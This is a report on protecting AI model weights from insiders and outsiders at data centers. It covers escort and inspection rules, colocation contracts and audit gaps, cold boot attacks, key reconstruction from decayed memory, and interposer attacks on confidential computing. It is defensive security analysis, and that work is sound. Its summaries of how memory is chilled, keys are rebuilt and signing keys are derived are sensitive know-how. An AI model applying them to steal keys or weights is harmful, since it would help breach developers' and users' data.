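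Recording could also conflict with the draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which bans wireless devices from Red Zones, along with conferencing equipment such as cameras. The ban clearly rules out a wireless camera worn on the technician's head, but a developer would need to establish whether a wired security camera is acceptable.

Inspection after a repair can reveal an extra device, a replaced cable or a drill hole. One of RAND's example measures for SL5 is a weekly inspection of every device on the isolated network. If each check took ten minutes, 12,500 servers would need about 2,080 hours a week, or 52 full-time inspectors. RAND's ban on working alone would double that to 104. Checking only the servers repaired that day would take less than seven hours, but would miss tampering by someone who opened a server without a ticket.

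A visual inspection won't reveal altered firmware. Software can compare a server's firmware with a trusted copy, though malicious firmware may return false data about itself. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to reject any firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed. They also recommend inspecting critical hardware before its first use, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Doing this at the rack would delay a repair, but the operator could test spare parts in storage and seal them until a technician needs them.

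An operator with limited staff should therefore probably give priority to removing the drives before outsiders start work, testing spare parts in advance and inspecting each server after repair. Escorts are still needed to keep visitors away from other machines, but they shouldn't be the main protection against a skilled person with the right tools and a plausible reason to open the server.

### Testing the doors and the escorts

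Operators at the Uptime Institute event said data centers should occasionally hire firms to try to break in, both physically and through the network. RAND recommends testing physical access at SL3 and, at SL4, a more demanding exercise in which testers imitate a real attacker.

Heslin and Lawrence treat access to the site, the building and the server racks as separate threats, and a tester who starts at the fence may measure only the first two. Testing the escorts requires a real badge and a valid ticket. The tester can then open the wrong server, try to leave with a dummy drive, or ask the escort to fetch a tool. Operators could record how often the escort or exit guard objects, and repeat the test on night shifts, when fewer people are around.

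### What developers have published

Developers have published general commitments to protect more capable models with stronger security. RAND cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, as examples. Outsiders can learn little about repairs from a commitment to a security standard unless it also covers who may open a server and who must be present.

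Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft SL5 Standard. Thiergart and colleagues thank Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and OpenAI's chief information security officer by name. They add that the people named don't necessarily endorse everything in the document, so the acknowledgment doesn't commit either company to following the standard's escort rules.

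In the 2025 talk, Thiergart also thought some especially advanced developers might be starting on SL4 measures. Even a developer that had completed SL4 could let an approved technician work alone, because RAND does not rule this out until SL5.

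## What changes when a colocation company runs the building?

An AI developer that owns its data center can change the access rules whenever it likes. In a colocation company's building, it has to buy or negotiate those rules, and it can't dismiss the guards or technicians who break them. Some of these workers may be employed by subcontractors rather than by the colocation company itself.

### Four hosting arrangements

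A developer can run its own site, lease a whole building, rent a caged area in a shared building, or rent accelerators in a provider's racks. The table shows who usually does each job under each arrangement. The cage column follows the published rules of Equinix, one of the largest colocation companies. The other columns show typical practice, but a contract can change any of them.

| | Own site | Leased building | Cage in a shared building | Rented accelerators |
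|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer of the technicians | Developer | Developer for the servers, landlord for power and cooling | Developer, its vendors, or the operator if the developer orders remote hands | Provider |
| Holder of the keys | Developer | Developer, with some access for the landlord | Operator, unless the developer arranges its own locks | Provider |
| Keeper of the camera footage | Developer | Whoever runs security under the lease | Operator, though the developer can add cameras | Provider |
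| Owner of failed parts | Developer | Developer | Developer | Provider |

Google runs many of its own data centers. OpenAI has rented accelerators from Microsoft, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. A developer that rents accelerators has the least control over the hardware. If a drive holding its weights fails, the provider's technician removes it and the provider decides what happens to it, unless the contract gives the developer a role in that decision. Encryption protects the data on that drive if the key is stored elsewhere, and some processors can encrypt memory to protect it from the machine's operator.

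Companies can combine these arrangements. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe built the data center, Oracle leases it, and OpenAI uses the computing power. Amazon's cloud business rents secure areas inside Equinix's buildings, according to TechRadar's *Equinix restricts customer access to its data centers as cornavirus crisis hits*. A developer that rents from a cloud company may therefore depend on a building operator with which it has no contract.

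### Who can open the cage

Equinix puts one camera inside each private cage, facing the door. The footage should show who came in, but it may not show which drive they removed. A customer can order more cameras or, with Equinix's approval, install its own, as long as they film only the customer's space.

Equinix also offers a two-person rule by custom order. The door opens only if two authorized people present their credentials within a set time. This prevents anyone from entering alone, but the lock can't keep the second person from leaving.

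A customer may add its own card readers if they don't override Equinix's system, and it must give Equinix two cards. The customer can instead replace Equinix's system and take responsibility for all access to the cage. In both cases, Equinix keeps the right to enter in an emergency.

Many customers probably never change the default settings, which favor convenience. Equinix told customers in *Other operational changes* (2026) that it would enter their cages and cabinets without asking unless they had registered a restriction. This applies to service orders and to routine maintenance such as testing fire systems or replacing lights. A developer that forgets to register a restriction may therefore have unexpected people in its cage.

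The customer also has to maintain its own list of authorized people. According to Equinix's *Entering and Exiting an IBX*, a person's access lapses after 365 days without a visit. If a developer fires a technician and forgets to update the list, that technician's access could remain valid for months.

### What a remote-hands contract covers

Equinix technicians install, move, label or troubleshoot equipment on the customer's instructions through a remote-hands service called Smart Hands. The terms below come from Equinix's contract for US federal customers. Commercial terms may differ, and a large AI developer can probably negotiate better ones.

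The contract limits Smart Hands to "visual and physical support of hardware", with no access to customer data. That separation makes sense for software, but a technician who removes an unencrypted drive also has the data on it.

Equinix limits its liability for a Smart Hands job to the fee for that job, except where the law forbids this. If a job costs, at a guess, $500, the customer can normally recover no more than that, even for the loss of a model that cost millions to train. Equinix also agrees to carry $5 million of professional and cyber liability insurance, but this doesn't raise the limit.

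The confidentiality terms may not help much either. Under the contract, placing equipment that contains information in an Equinix building does not count as disclosing that information to Equinix, so the company's duty to protect confidential information probably doesn't extend to model weights on a hosted drive. This is reasonable from Equinix's point of view, since it doesn't know what its customers store, but it leaves the developer with little protection beyond its own precautions.

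Equinix promises to report unauthorized access to a cage or cabinet within 24 hours of discovering it, or as soon as is practical. But a technician with a valid work order is authorized to be there, so it is unclear whether the promise covers a drive stolen during the job. Equinix also doesn't monitor customers' equipment, so the developer has to notice that a drive is missing and check whether a work order explains it.

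The technician may work for yet another company. Equinix can assign its duties to contractors, although it remains responsible for their work. A developer that wants to vet everyone who touches its servers would need an additional agreement covering those contractors.

Customers can also send their own vendors. Under the rules in Equinix's *Scheduling a Work Visit*, the customer names up to ten visitors and describes the work, and each visitor shows a government photo ID and scans a personal QR code. One ticket can cover 14 days, with access at any hour. Equinix will escort visitors to the cage for free, but the customer must order and pay for supervision during the work separately. A customer who assumes the free escort stays to watch may leave a vendor alone with the servers.

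Equipment left behind when the contract ends is a further risk. If a customer doesn't remove it or give instructions within ten days, Equinix may treat it as abandoned and sell or dispose of it. The contract doesn't require Equinix to wipe the drives first. A frontier developer is unlikely to leave behind a room full of accelerators, but it might overlook a storage server, and a failed startup might abandon its equipment.

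### Shared loading docks and cable rooms

In a shared building, new servers often arrive at a dock that every customer uses. The operator's staff may receive a shipment and hold it until the customer collects it. While it is held, someone could open a crate and alter a server before its owner has seen it. TechRadar reported that when Equinix restricted visits early in the COVID-19 pandemic, its own staff moved new equipment to customers' racks or a holding bay.

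Sealed crates and serial number checks would reveal some of this tampering but cannot rule out altered firmware. The developer can also meet each delivery and take it straight to the cage, leaving less time for anyone to interfere.

Equinix requires customers to submit an outbound shipment ticket, which a guard verifies before the equipment leaves. This should stop a thief without a ticket from removing a server. It is less useful against someone who can create tickets in the developer's account, so the developer should protect that account as carefully as its door keys.

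Cables from different customers and network companies meet in shared rooms, often called meet-me rooms. Someone inside could disconnect a customer's link or try to intercept its traffic. EdgeConneX, another colocation company, allows people into these rooms only with an escort it arranges. Encrypting traffic before it leaves the customer's cage protects the data if someone intercepts it, but doesn't prevent disconnection.

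### What a SOC 2 report covers

Operators often answer security questions by providing a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines their controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period.

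Telehouse, which runs data centers in London, has a Type 1 report (Telehouse 2026). The accounting firm BDO concluded that Telehouse's controls were suitably designed as of 28 February 2026. It did not test whether staff followed them, so a visitor rule could pass even if guards ignored it. BDO also accepts no liability to customers who rely on the report.

In its SOC 2 report, Telehouse marked several criteria as not applicable. One requires an organization to make data on equipment unreadable before it stops protecting the equipment. Telehouse explained that it does not destroy equipment or data for colocation customers. Another covers malicious software. These exclusions are reasonable for a company that rents out space, but a customer who knows only that Telehouse has a SOC 2 report could think the auditor checked both.

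BDO also based its opinion on the assumption that customers apply certain controls of their own, which it did not evaluate. If a developer never removes former employees from its access list, those people can still enter, and the operator can still have a clean report.

EdgeConneX's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) provides stronger evidence because its auditor tested whether controls worked from May 2024 to April 2025. But it leaves out the data center staffing and monitoring that two subcontractors, IES and Salute, provide. The auditor assumed that their controls were suitable and did not check them.

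This is a large exclusion. The audit lists 54 data centers in 37 markets, while EdgeConneX had nearly 200 employees. Keeping one person on duty around the clock at all 54 sites would take:

54 × 168 hours a week ÷ 40 hours per person ≈ 227 people

That is more than the company's entire workforce, including executives and salespeople. EdgeConneX may not staff every site all night, but subcontractors probably do much of the work at its sites. So the people the audit left out may be the ones most likely to open a customer's cage.

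A customer can ask for the subcontractors' own reports, though those may also have exclusions. In 2022, the hosting company Flexential used Equinix's buildings for its European cloud operations and depended on Equinix's controls. In 2018, ColoHouse relied on Digital Realty for physical security. A customer of either company would need at least two reports to learn how its servers were guarded.

Operators also choose which subjects the accountant examines. Telehouse and EdgeConneX chose security and availability. Equinix's *SOC 2 Report for Global Data Center Housing Services*, for November 2021 to October 2022, covers the same two subjects. Flexential chose those two and confidentiality. A developer should check the subjects, the dates and the excluded companies before relying heavily on any of these reports.

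The developer should also check how long the operator keeps camera footage. Telehouse keeps it for at least 30 days and EdgeConneX for more than 90. If the developer counts its spare and retired drives only twice a year, the footage of a theft may be gone by the time anyone looks for it.

### The missing Health Net drives

The owner of drives may learn little after another company loses them. Health Net, a US health insurer, had hired IBM to manage its computer systems. On 21 January 2011, IBM told Health Net that it could not find several server drives previously used in the data center in Rancho Cordova, California, according to a court entry reproduced in Lawzilla's *Sharon Marie Shurtleff vs. Health Net of California Inc*.

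Nine missing drives contained names, addresses, health information, Social Security numbers and financial details. Early reports put the number of people affected at 1.9 million, but a later notice authorized by the Superior Court of California put it at about 2.2 million. iTnews' *1.9m casualties of IBM health record loss* reported that it was unclear when the drives had disappeared or whether they were encrypted.

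Health Net announced the loss on 14 March, 52 days after IBM's warning. eWeek's *Health Net Delays Notification of Data Breach Involving 2 Million People* (2011) reported criticism of the delay. According to the court notice, the letters to affected people were dated from 14 March to 19 September, so Health Net may have needed months to work out whose records were on the drives.

Several people sued. Health Net denied their claims and said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed or misused the data. In a settlement, it agreed to provide credit monitoring and to reimburse documented losses from identity theft, up to $50,000 per person and $2 million in total, or about 91 cents for each person affected. The claimants' lawyers asked for up to $2.2 million in fees. In 2014, both sides asked the court for final approval of the settlement.

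Health Net had hired IBM to manage its systems but still had to notify millions of people and fund the settlement. People who accepted the settlement also gave up their claims against IBM. A developer in the same position could demand compensation from its contractor, but only as far as their contract allowed.

The case doesn't show that outsourcing makes theft more likely. No public evidence shows that anyone stole the drives, and IBM was managing Health Net's systems, a broader job than renting out space. Health Net had already lost a drive in May 2009 with data on 1.5 million people, which led to a $250,000 payment to Connecticut, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Seeks Protection for Connecticut Consumers in Data Breach* (2011).

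IBM knew that drives were missing, so it had some kind of inventory. The better lesson is that an inventory can't show who took a drive unless somebody recorded each person who had it. Those records matter most for retired drives, because no running server will raise an alarm when they disappear.

### Standards that leave out shared buildings

The US government has begun to write guidance for AI data centers, but the guidance does not yet cover the staff who open the cages. NIST's draft SP 800-239 (Guo and Tomlinson), published on 27 July 2026, leaves buildings and personnel to separate work. Comments on the draft closed on 25 September.

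The draft does address customers who share computing systems. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by lawyers at Wiley Rein, notes that the draft divides responsibility for security among data center operators, tenants and model owners, with more emphasis on the operators. The draft is voluntary for private companies, but the lawyers expect that the final version could enter government procurement rules and commercial contracts. A developer could then point to a public standard when negotiating with an operator, but would still need separate terms for guards and remote hands.

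The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that widely used security standards, including SOC 2 and NIST's SP 800-53, were not designed for AI training. For example, they don't adequately protect checkpoints, which are portable copies of the model. An operator could follow such a standard closely and still treat a drive full of checkpoints like any other drive.

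The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding rules for AI hardware. It also wants developers to isolate the networks used to manage servers and protect them as strictly as their most sensitive systems. This matters at a colocation site because a remote-hands technician may need to connect a cable to one of these networks, and an intruder on that network could reach many servers.

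But the analysis covers only training sites with one owner and one tenant, so it leaves out most of the questions that a shared building raises, such as who may enter a cage or who receives deliveries. Its recommendations should still help a developer that rents a cage, but someone has to decide which ones the operator will carry out.

RAND has also begun turning its security levels into more detailed standards. RAND's Jair Aguirre presented an SL3 standard at a workshop on 22 July, according to its program (NIST 2026). The standard could be especially useful for colocation because SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders.

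RAND's 2024 rules on outside companies limit how far a developer could rely on a colocation company. At security level 3 (SL3), the company could guard the doors and perhaps replace cables, but the developer would have to keep the company's technicians away from unencrypted weights. SL4 would rule out "remote hands" service, in which those technicians work on the protected machines for the developer. The draft SL5 Standard from Thiergart and colleagues would allow it under escort.

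### The case for colocation

A large operator may still guard a building better than a developer would. Guarding one entrance around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time people before counting holidays and sick leave. An operator can spread that cost over dozens of customers and hire managers who work only on physical security. A small developer with one room of servers would have to pay for all of this alone or accept weaker protection.

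Large operators also have more experience and face more outside scrutiny. The certification company Schellman has certified Equinix's worldwide data centers, including Smart Hands, under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Certification means that outsiders examine the company's procedures, though a technician could still steal a drive. A developer running its first data center might not have comparable procedures.

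Dividing the work between two companies can make some insider attacks harder. If the colocation company controls the doors and cameras, a dishonest employee of the developer can't easily erase the record of a late-night visit. If the developer controls the encryption keys, a dishonest guard who takes a drive can't read it. In a developer's own building, one senior employee might control both the building's security systems and the keys.

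This advantage disappears if the operator and the developer don't compare their records. The operator knows who entered the cage and the developer knows which drives stopped responding, so each could overlook a theft that would be obvious from the combined records. Matching the records every day would take little work, because software could do most of it.

There seem to be no public figures comparing rates of theft or tampering at colocation sites and developers' own sites. The argument for colocation therefore rests on cost and experience, and it is strongest for small developers. A company that spends billions of dollars on accelerators can afford good guards and can lease a whole building to keep other customers out. A developer that needs only a cage should probably let the operator guard the entrances but use its own technicians for any work inside a server.

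## Can memory be read after a server loses power?

A server's working memory keeps its contents briefly after the power goes off. A technician who removes a memory module quickly enough, or chills it first, may be able to read it in another computer. Security researchers call this a cold boot attack. It threatens encryption keys much more than model weights.

### Why memory fades slowly

DRAM stores each bit in a cell with a tiny capacitor that holds an electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the computer has to refresh every cell by reading and rewriting it, typically every 32 or 64 milliseconds. If refreshing stops, each cell drifts to a "ground state" of either 0 or 1, depending on its wiring.

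The refresh interval is short because even rare errors would crash programs. Most cells hold their data much longer without a refresh, according to *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023).

Charge leaks from memory chips more slowly when they are cold. *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* (2022) reports tests of 368 low-power DRAM chips left without refresh for up to about four seconds. The failure rate rose roughly tenfold for every 10 °C of warming.

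### The 2008 experiments

In *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman, Schoen and colleagues tested six computers made between 1999 and 2007. They filled part of the memory with a random pattern, cut the power, and counted the wrong bits after restoring it. An error rate of 50% means that none of the pattern is left, since random guessing would also get half the bits wrong.

At normal operating temperatures, the machine whose memory faded fastest lost everything in about 2.5 seconds, and the slowest took about 35 seconds on average. Newer memory tended to fade faster. The researchers also chilled modules to about −50 °C by spraying them with an upturned can of compressed-air duster. One DDR2 module from 2006 lost everything within 80 seconds without cooling, but had only 0.18% of its bits wrong after the same time at −50 °C. A module from the 1999 machine had 0.17% of its bits wrong after an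 hour outside the computer in liquid nitrogen.

Halderman and colleagues showed three ways to read the leftover data. An attacker can restart the computer with a very small program that copies the memory, cut the power briefly so that the operating system cannot erase anything, or move the modules to another computer. The data stops decaying as soon as the memory has power again, so the attacker only has to hurry until then.

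### Rebuilding a damaged key

Even a few wrong bits make a key useless, and finding them by guessing is slow. If a tenth of the 1s in a 256-bit key have turned to 0s, an attacker who tries every possible correction faces more than 2⁵⁶ (about 72 quadrillion) candidates.

Halderman and colleagues avoided this by using other data in memory. The standard cipher AES expands its key into a series of "round keys", and most encryption programs keep the whole series in memory to save time. For a 128-bit key, the series is 176 bytes long, eleven times the length of the key. A fixed rule links each part to the others, so they could search for the key whose series best matched the damaged copy. With 10% of the bits decayed, they could rebuild nearly any 128-bit AES key within a few seconds. At 30%, they rebuilt about half of the keys within 30 seconds.

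The same rule also helps locate the key, because almost nothing else in memory follows it. The researchers used these methods to defeat several disk encryption products, including Microsoft's BitLocker and Apple's FileVault.

RSA private keys, which servers use to prove their identity, tolerate fewer errors. For 2048-bit keys, the median reconstruction took 4.5 seconds with 4% decay and 2.5 minutes with 6%. Researchers are still extending the method to other kinds of keys, and *FrozenTRU* (Kaihara, Tibouchi and Abe, 2026) applies it to a family of digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers.

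### Newer modules and memory scrambling

In *Bringing Forensic Readiness to Modern Computer Firmware*, Latzo, Hantke and colleagues (2025) summarize the research and report that memory modules newer than DDR2 were harder to move between computers. But cooling still preserved data in the five DDR3 and two DDR4 modules that Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues (2017) tested in *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot*. At normal temperatures, the modules lost a significant fraction of their data within 3 seconds of losing power. At about −25 °C, they kept 90–99% of it during a transfer of about 5 seconds, which is enough to rebuild an AES key.

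Newer processors added a second obstacle by scrambling data before writing it to memory. The processor combines each block with a pseudo-random pattern and reverses the step when it reads the block back. Intel introduced scrambling to reduce electrical noise, but later described it as a way to protect the contents too.

The DDR3 scrambler used only 16 patterns per memory channel. In *Lest We Forget*, Bauer, Gruhn and Freiling (2016) could undo it completely if they knew 128 bytes of the original contents, and later needed only 50. The DDR4 scrambler in Intel's 2015 processors used 4,096 patterns per channel. But scrambling a block of zeros produces the pattern itself, and memory usually contains many such blocks. Yitbarek and colleagues collected every pattern from less than 16 MB of memory and recovered the key to an encrypted disk volume.

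The search would take 21 hours for 8 GB of memory on one eight-core processor. At that rate, the 2 TB in NVIDIA's DGX B300 server would take about 220 days, but an attacker could divide the work among 100 machines and finish in just over two days.

### Measurements on DDR5

The most recent measurements appear to be in *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025), by the firmware company 3mdeb, which tested six DDR4 and six DDR5 modules in a room at about 18 °C. The three desktop DDR5 modules had lost everything by the time the computer came back on, even when 3mdeb restored power at once. The three laptop DDR5 modules kept some data through an immediate restart after a normal shutdown, but lost it within 4 seconds.

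Five of the six DDR4 modules lost their data within 7 seconds. The sixth, a 4 GB module from Kingston, had only 5.8% of its bits wrong after 20 seconds and took about two minutes to lose all its data. An 8 GB module from the same product line lost nearly all its data immediately, so an operator can't safely infer how long one module retains data from the results of a similar one.

3mdeb ran each series only once and didn't cool the modules. There appear to be no published measurements of cooled DDR5. This gap matters because an attacker would probably cool the modules, and cooling greatly extended retention in every earlier generation that researchers tested.

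The tests also leave out the error-correcting (ECC) memory that servers normally use. 3mdeb tried to measure it, but the server's firmware overwrites ECC memory at startup. This protects data from someone who restarts the same server, but not from a thief who moves the modules to a machine that skips the overwriting, as Halderman and colleagues warned in 2008.

### High-bandwidth memory

An accelerator's HBM is also DRAM, but it shares a package with the chip, so nobody can unplug it like a memory module. A thief would have to restart the accelerator and read the HBM before anything overwrote it.

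There appears to be no public measurement of how long HBM keeps data after it loses power. The closest is *ColumnDisturb* (2025), a study of memory errors that left HBM2 chips, an older type, without refresh for one, two and four seconds. The chips still had power, so this didn't test a cold boot attack. But *ColumnDisturb* notes that HBM2 and DDR4 have the same arrangement of cells, which suggests that both would lose data at similar speeds if they were equally warm.

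HBM is probably warmer in practice. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) reports average idle temperatures of 51 to 63 °C for ten HBM2 chips. If early failures in HBM increase tenfold with every 10 °C, as measured on low-power DRAM, a chip 20 °C warmer would have about a hundred times as many. Chilling HBM before cutting the power would also be awkward, because a heat sink or a liquid-cooled plate covers the package. A thief would therefore probably have at most a few seconds to recover the data, though only a direct test could confirm this.

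Accelerator makers don't appear to publish retention times either, and outsiders can't easily find out exactly when an accelerator clears its HBM. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) calls the available information about NVIDIA's GPU security features "fragmented and incomplete". A developer may have to ask the manufacturer or run its own tests.

Resetting an accelerator may be riskier than switching it off. If the HBM keeps its power and nothing clears it, the data remains and the next program may be able to read it. In *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016), Zhou, Diao and colleagues recovered data that programs such as Google Chrome and Adobe Reader had left in GPU memory after closing. Manufacturers have since fixed many weaknesses of this kind, according to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024).

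But similar problems have kept appearing. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that one program could use software alone to reconstruct a language model's answers from data left in a small memory area inside the GPU chip. A manufacturer's engineer who runs diagnostic software on a faulty accelerator could have a similar opportunity, so the operator should overwrite the HBM or cut the power before the engineer starts.

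### Attacks on memory inside the chip

Processors and accelerators also contain a small amount of SRAM, a faster kind of memory, in their caches and registers. SRAM loses its contents within milliseconds of losing power, and chilling it doesn't preserve them much longer. Some designers therefore keep keys in SRAM instead of DRAM, but researchers have found several ways around this protection.

*SRAM Has No Chill* describes the Volt Boot attack, in which an outside supply keeps the SRAM powered while the rest of the chip restarts. UntrustZone exploits gradual physical changes that stored data causes in SRAM. Nino, Minning and Guan (2026) report in *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* that UntrustZone recovered keys from 13 devices, each in under 24 hours.

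Other attacks stop the chip's clock, the signal that moves it from one step to the next. The data then stays unchanged long enough for an attacker to read it with laboratory equipment. *Chypnosis* (Mitard and colleagues, 2025) stopped the clock by suddenly lowering the voltage. *Chypothermia* (Dana, Butler and colleagues, 2026) did it with liquid nitrogen.

| Attack | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|
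| Volt Boot | Voltage probe and a device for starting other software | Contents of caches, internal memory and some registers |
| UntrustZone | Possession of the device for up to a day | AES keys |
| Chypnosis | Control of the chip's voltage, and either laser imaging or equipment for measuring impedance | Secret bits from a frozen chip |
| Chypothermia | Liquid nitrogen, then laser imaging or a similar method | Stopped clocks on three chips, with data still in place |
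| Chypothermia and Chypnosis combined | Cooling to −36 °C, a signal generator to drop the voltage, then imaging | Stopped the clock without triggering a clock sensor |

Dana and colleagues tested programmable chips from AMD and Microchip and found that the chips' clocks failed at temperatures from −100 to −176 °C. One chip stopped for more than five minutes, and its counters resumed from the same values when it warmed up. OpenTitan, a security chip design, is supposed to erase its keys when it detects tampering, but the researchers also stopped it from doing so.

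The tests did not include any GPUs. An attacker would also need to know where on the chip the secret is and remove cooling hardware from the circuit board. The combined attack also requires removing some electrical components from the board. A technician seems unlikely to do this during a repair in a busy data center.

A stolen or returned part is a more plausible target, because the attacker can take it to a laboratory. Laboratories rent out imaging equipment for a few hundred dollars an hour, so access to it is less of an obstacle than it might seem. The weights will be gone from memory by then, but a chip with a permanently stored key may load that key each time it starts. If many servers share the key, one discarded part could put all of them at risk.

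### Why keys are easier to steal than weights

An expanded 256-bit AES key is only 240 bytes long, and its redundancy lets an attacker correct many errors. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters is about four billion times larger, and no simple rule links one parameter to the next.

Small error rates can therefore damage much of the model. If 1% of bits are wrong at random, the share of one-byte parameters with at least one error is:

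1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.077, or 7.7%

If each bit had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, about 57% of 8-bit parameters would contain at least one error. Some errors would barely change a parameter, while others could turn a small number into a large one. ECC memory stores extra bits that could help a thief correct some errors. It is unclear how well a model would run with the remaining errors, but a perfect copy from a drive would be better.

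Servers also usually spread data across several memory modules, so a single module would contain only scattered pieces of the weights. To get a full copy from DRAM, a thief might have to chill and remove every module in the server. The copy in HBM is spread over several accelerators, which are even harder to read.

Damaged records of private conversations are easier to use than damaged weights. If 1% of bits were wrong, about one character in 13 would change, and a person could still read most of the text. At 10%, 3mdeb found a sample sentence hard to understand.

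In the most realistic theft, therefore, someone takes both a memory module and a drive from the same server. If software encrypts the drive, the module may contain the key, and the drive may hold a complete, error-free copy of a model. This wouldn't work the same way on a self-encrypting drive, because its key stays inside the drive.

### Clearing memory, waiting and moving keys

The simplest defense is to erase keys and other sensitive data during shutdown. This works if the server shuts down normally, but an attacker can prevent the erasure by pulling the power cable.

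Many computers have a backup protection against sudden power loss, called a memory overwrite request. MacSurfer's *Winter is coming* explains that the firmware sets a flag telling the computer to wipe its memory at the next start. The operating system removes the flag only after erasing its secrets, so a sudden power cut leaves the flag in place. But the wipe happens in the original computer, so a thief can avoid it by moving the memory modules to another. *CODIC* (2021) proposes building the wipe into the memory chips, so they would erase their contents whenever they received power, in any machine.

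Waiting after shutdown uses little accelerator time and needs no new hardware. 3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) recommends guarding a computer for two minutes after shutdown unless the owner has tested its memory. This advice covers DDR4 and DDR5 without error correction, at room temperature. A cautious data center could wait ten minutes, since it doesn't have equivalent figures for server memory. With 40 repairs a day on eight-accelerator servers, a ten-minute wait would take up about 53 of the 2.4 million accelerator-hours available each day in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators.

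The delay may be even less of a burden than that, because broken servers often sit idle for hours before a technician is free. The operator can switch the server off remotely as soon as it breaks and keep the rack locked until the data in memory has faded. If the server stays on, its keys may still be in memory when the technician arrives.

A waiting period fails if someone chills the memory first, as *CODIC* points out. The rule therefore has to keep people away from the server before it loses power as well as afterward. A technician allowed to open a running server could cool the modules before switching it off, and only a competent escort or a camera would be likely to catch this.

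Operators can also keep drive keys out of DRAM. Yitbarek and colleagues describe two research systems that store the keys in processor registers. Both need a modified operating system, and encryption is typically slower because the processor has to recompute the round keys each time. Both also leave user data and weights in DRAM. Memory encryption protects those as well as the keys, and some ordinary computers already have it. 3mdeb used special firmware to turn it off before testing the desktop DDR5 modules.

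## Can someone at the rack tap a running server?

A technician can fit a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its socket to observe or alter data moving between the memory and the processor. Technicians normally have to switch a server off to unplug memory, so the interposer has to go in during a repair or before delivery, but it can then stay in place while the server runs. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues built one that takes minutes to install (*DDRop*, 2026).

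On an ordinary server, the interposer captures the data itself, perhaps lightly scrambled. Many newer servers can encrypt their memory as part of confidential computing, a set of processor features meant to protect a customer's data even from the company that runs the machine. Since 2025, several research teams have defeated these features with cheap interposers.

### How confidential computing works

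The processor encrypts data before sending it to memory and decrypts it when it comes back. The keys stay inside the processor. The operating system never has them, and neither does the hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines for different customers.

The processor also blocks the hypervisor from reading or changing the memory of each protected virtual machine. Intel's version of this technology is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects a single program, or part of one, in an "enclave".

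Attestation lets a customer check these protections remotely. As a virtual machine starts, trusted firmware computes a fingerprint of the software loaded into it. The server then signs a report containing the fingerprint, using a secret key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The customer checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with the expected one, and only then sends anything confidential, such as the key that decrypts an AI developer's model weights.

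NVIDIA has extended this system to its accelerators, but its version needs a protected processor, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). On servers with Blackwell accelerators, the customer checks an Intel TDX report together with a report from the GPU, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes. The older H100 encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU, but not the GPU's memory (HBM) or the direct links between GPUs. Blackwell also encrypts both of these, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025).

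### How encrypted memory leaks information

Current server processors use deterministic encryption, in which the result depends only on the key, the data and the memory address. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted version (the ciphertext) is the same both times. In this toy example, a program stores answers at two addresses:

| Write | Address | Data | Ciphertext on the wire |
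|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | YES | 7F2A |
| 2 | 100 | NO | C41D |
| 3 | 100 | YES | 7F2A |
| 4 | 200 | YES | 09B6 |

Someone watching the wire can tell without the key that writes 1 and 3 contain the same answer. If they know the first answer was YES, perhaps because they supplied the input, they can also read the third. They learn nothing about write 4, because its different address changes the ciphertext.

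This works only when the data has few possible values. Memory encryption typically works on blocks of 16 bytes, which have 2¹²⁸ possible values, so nobody can build a complete dictionary. Model weights are varied and don't change while a model is running, so repeated ciphertexts probably reveal little about them. But the weights may not be entirely safe, because a timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights through ciphertext patterns.

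Signing keys are more exposed. To make a common type of digital signature, known as ECDSA, a program picks a secret random number *k* and processes it in small pieces, looking up each piece in a table. If it handles a 256-bit number four bits at a time, an observer has to recognize one of only 16 table entries, 64 times. The signature satisfies:

s × k = h + r × d (modulo n)

Here *d* is the private key, and the observer can know every other value except *k*. Anyone who learns *k* from the table lookups can therefore calculate *d* from a single signature.

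Processors could prevent this by making the ciphertext different at every write. Intel's SGX for personal computers did so, but it supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory. Server versions support up to 1 TB but lack this protection, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weaker encryption to the increase in memory.

### Three attacks from 2025

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and teams from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and then TEE.fail. The costs in the table cover parts and equipment but exclude the researchers' time.

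| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Cost | About $50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Processors | 3rd-generation Intel Xeon with SGX; AMD with SEV-SNP | 3rd-generation Intel Xeon with SGX | 5th-generation Intel Xeon; AMD Zen 5 |
| What the researchers extracted | Sensitive data from protected memory | SGX attestation key | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
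| Other access | Brief visit, probably also control of the host software | Control of when the enclave runs | Modified operating system kernel |

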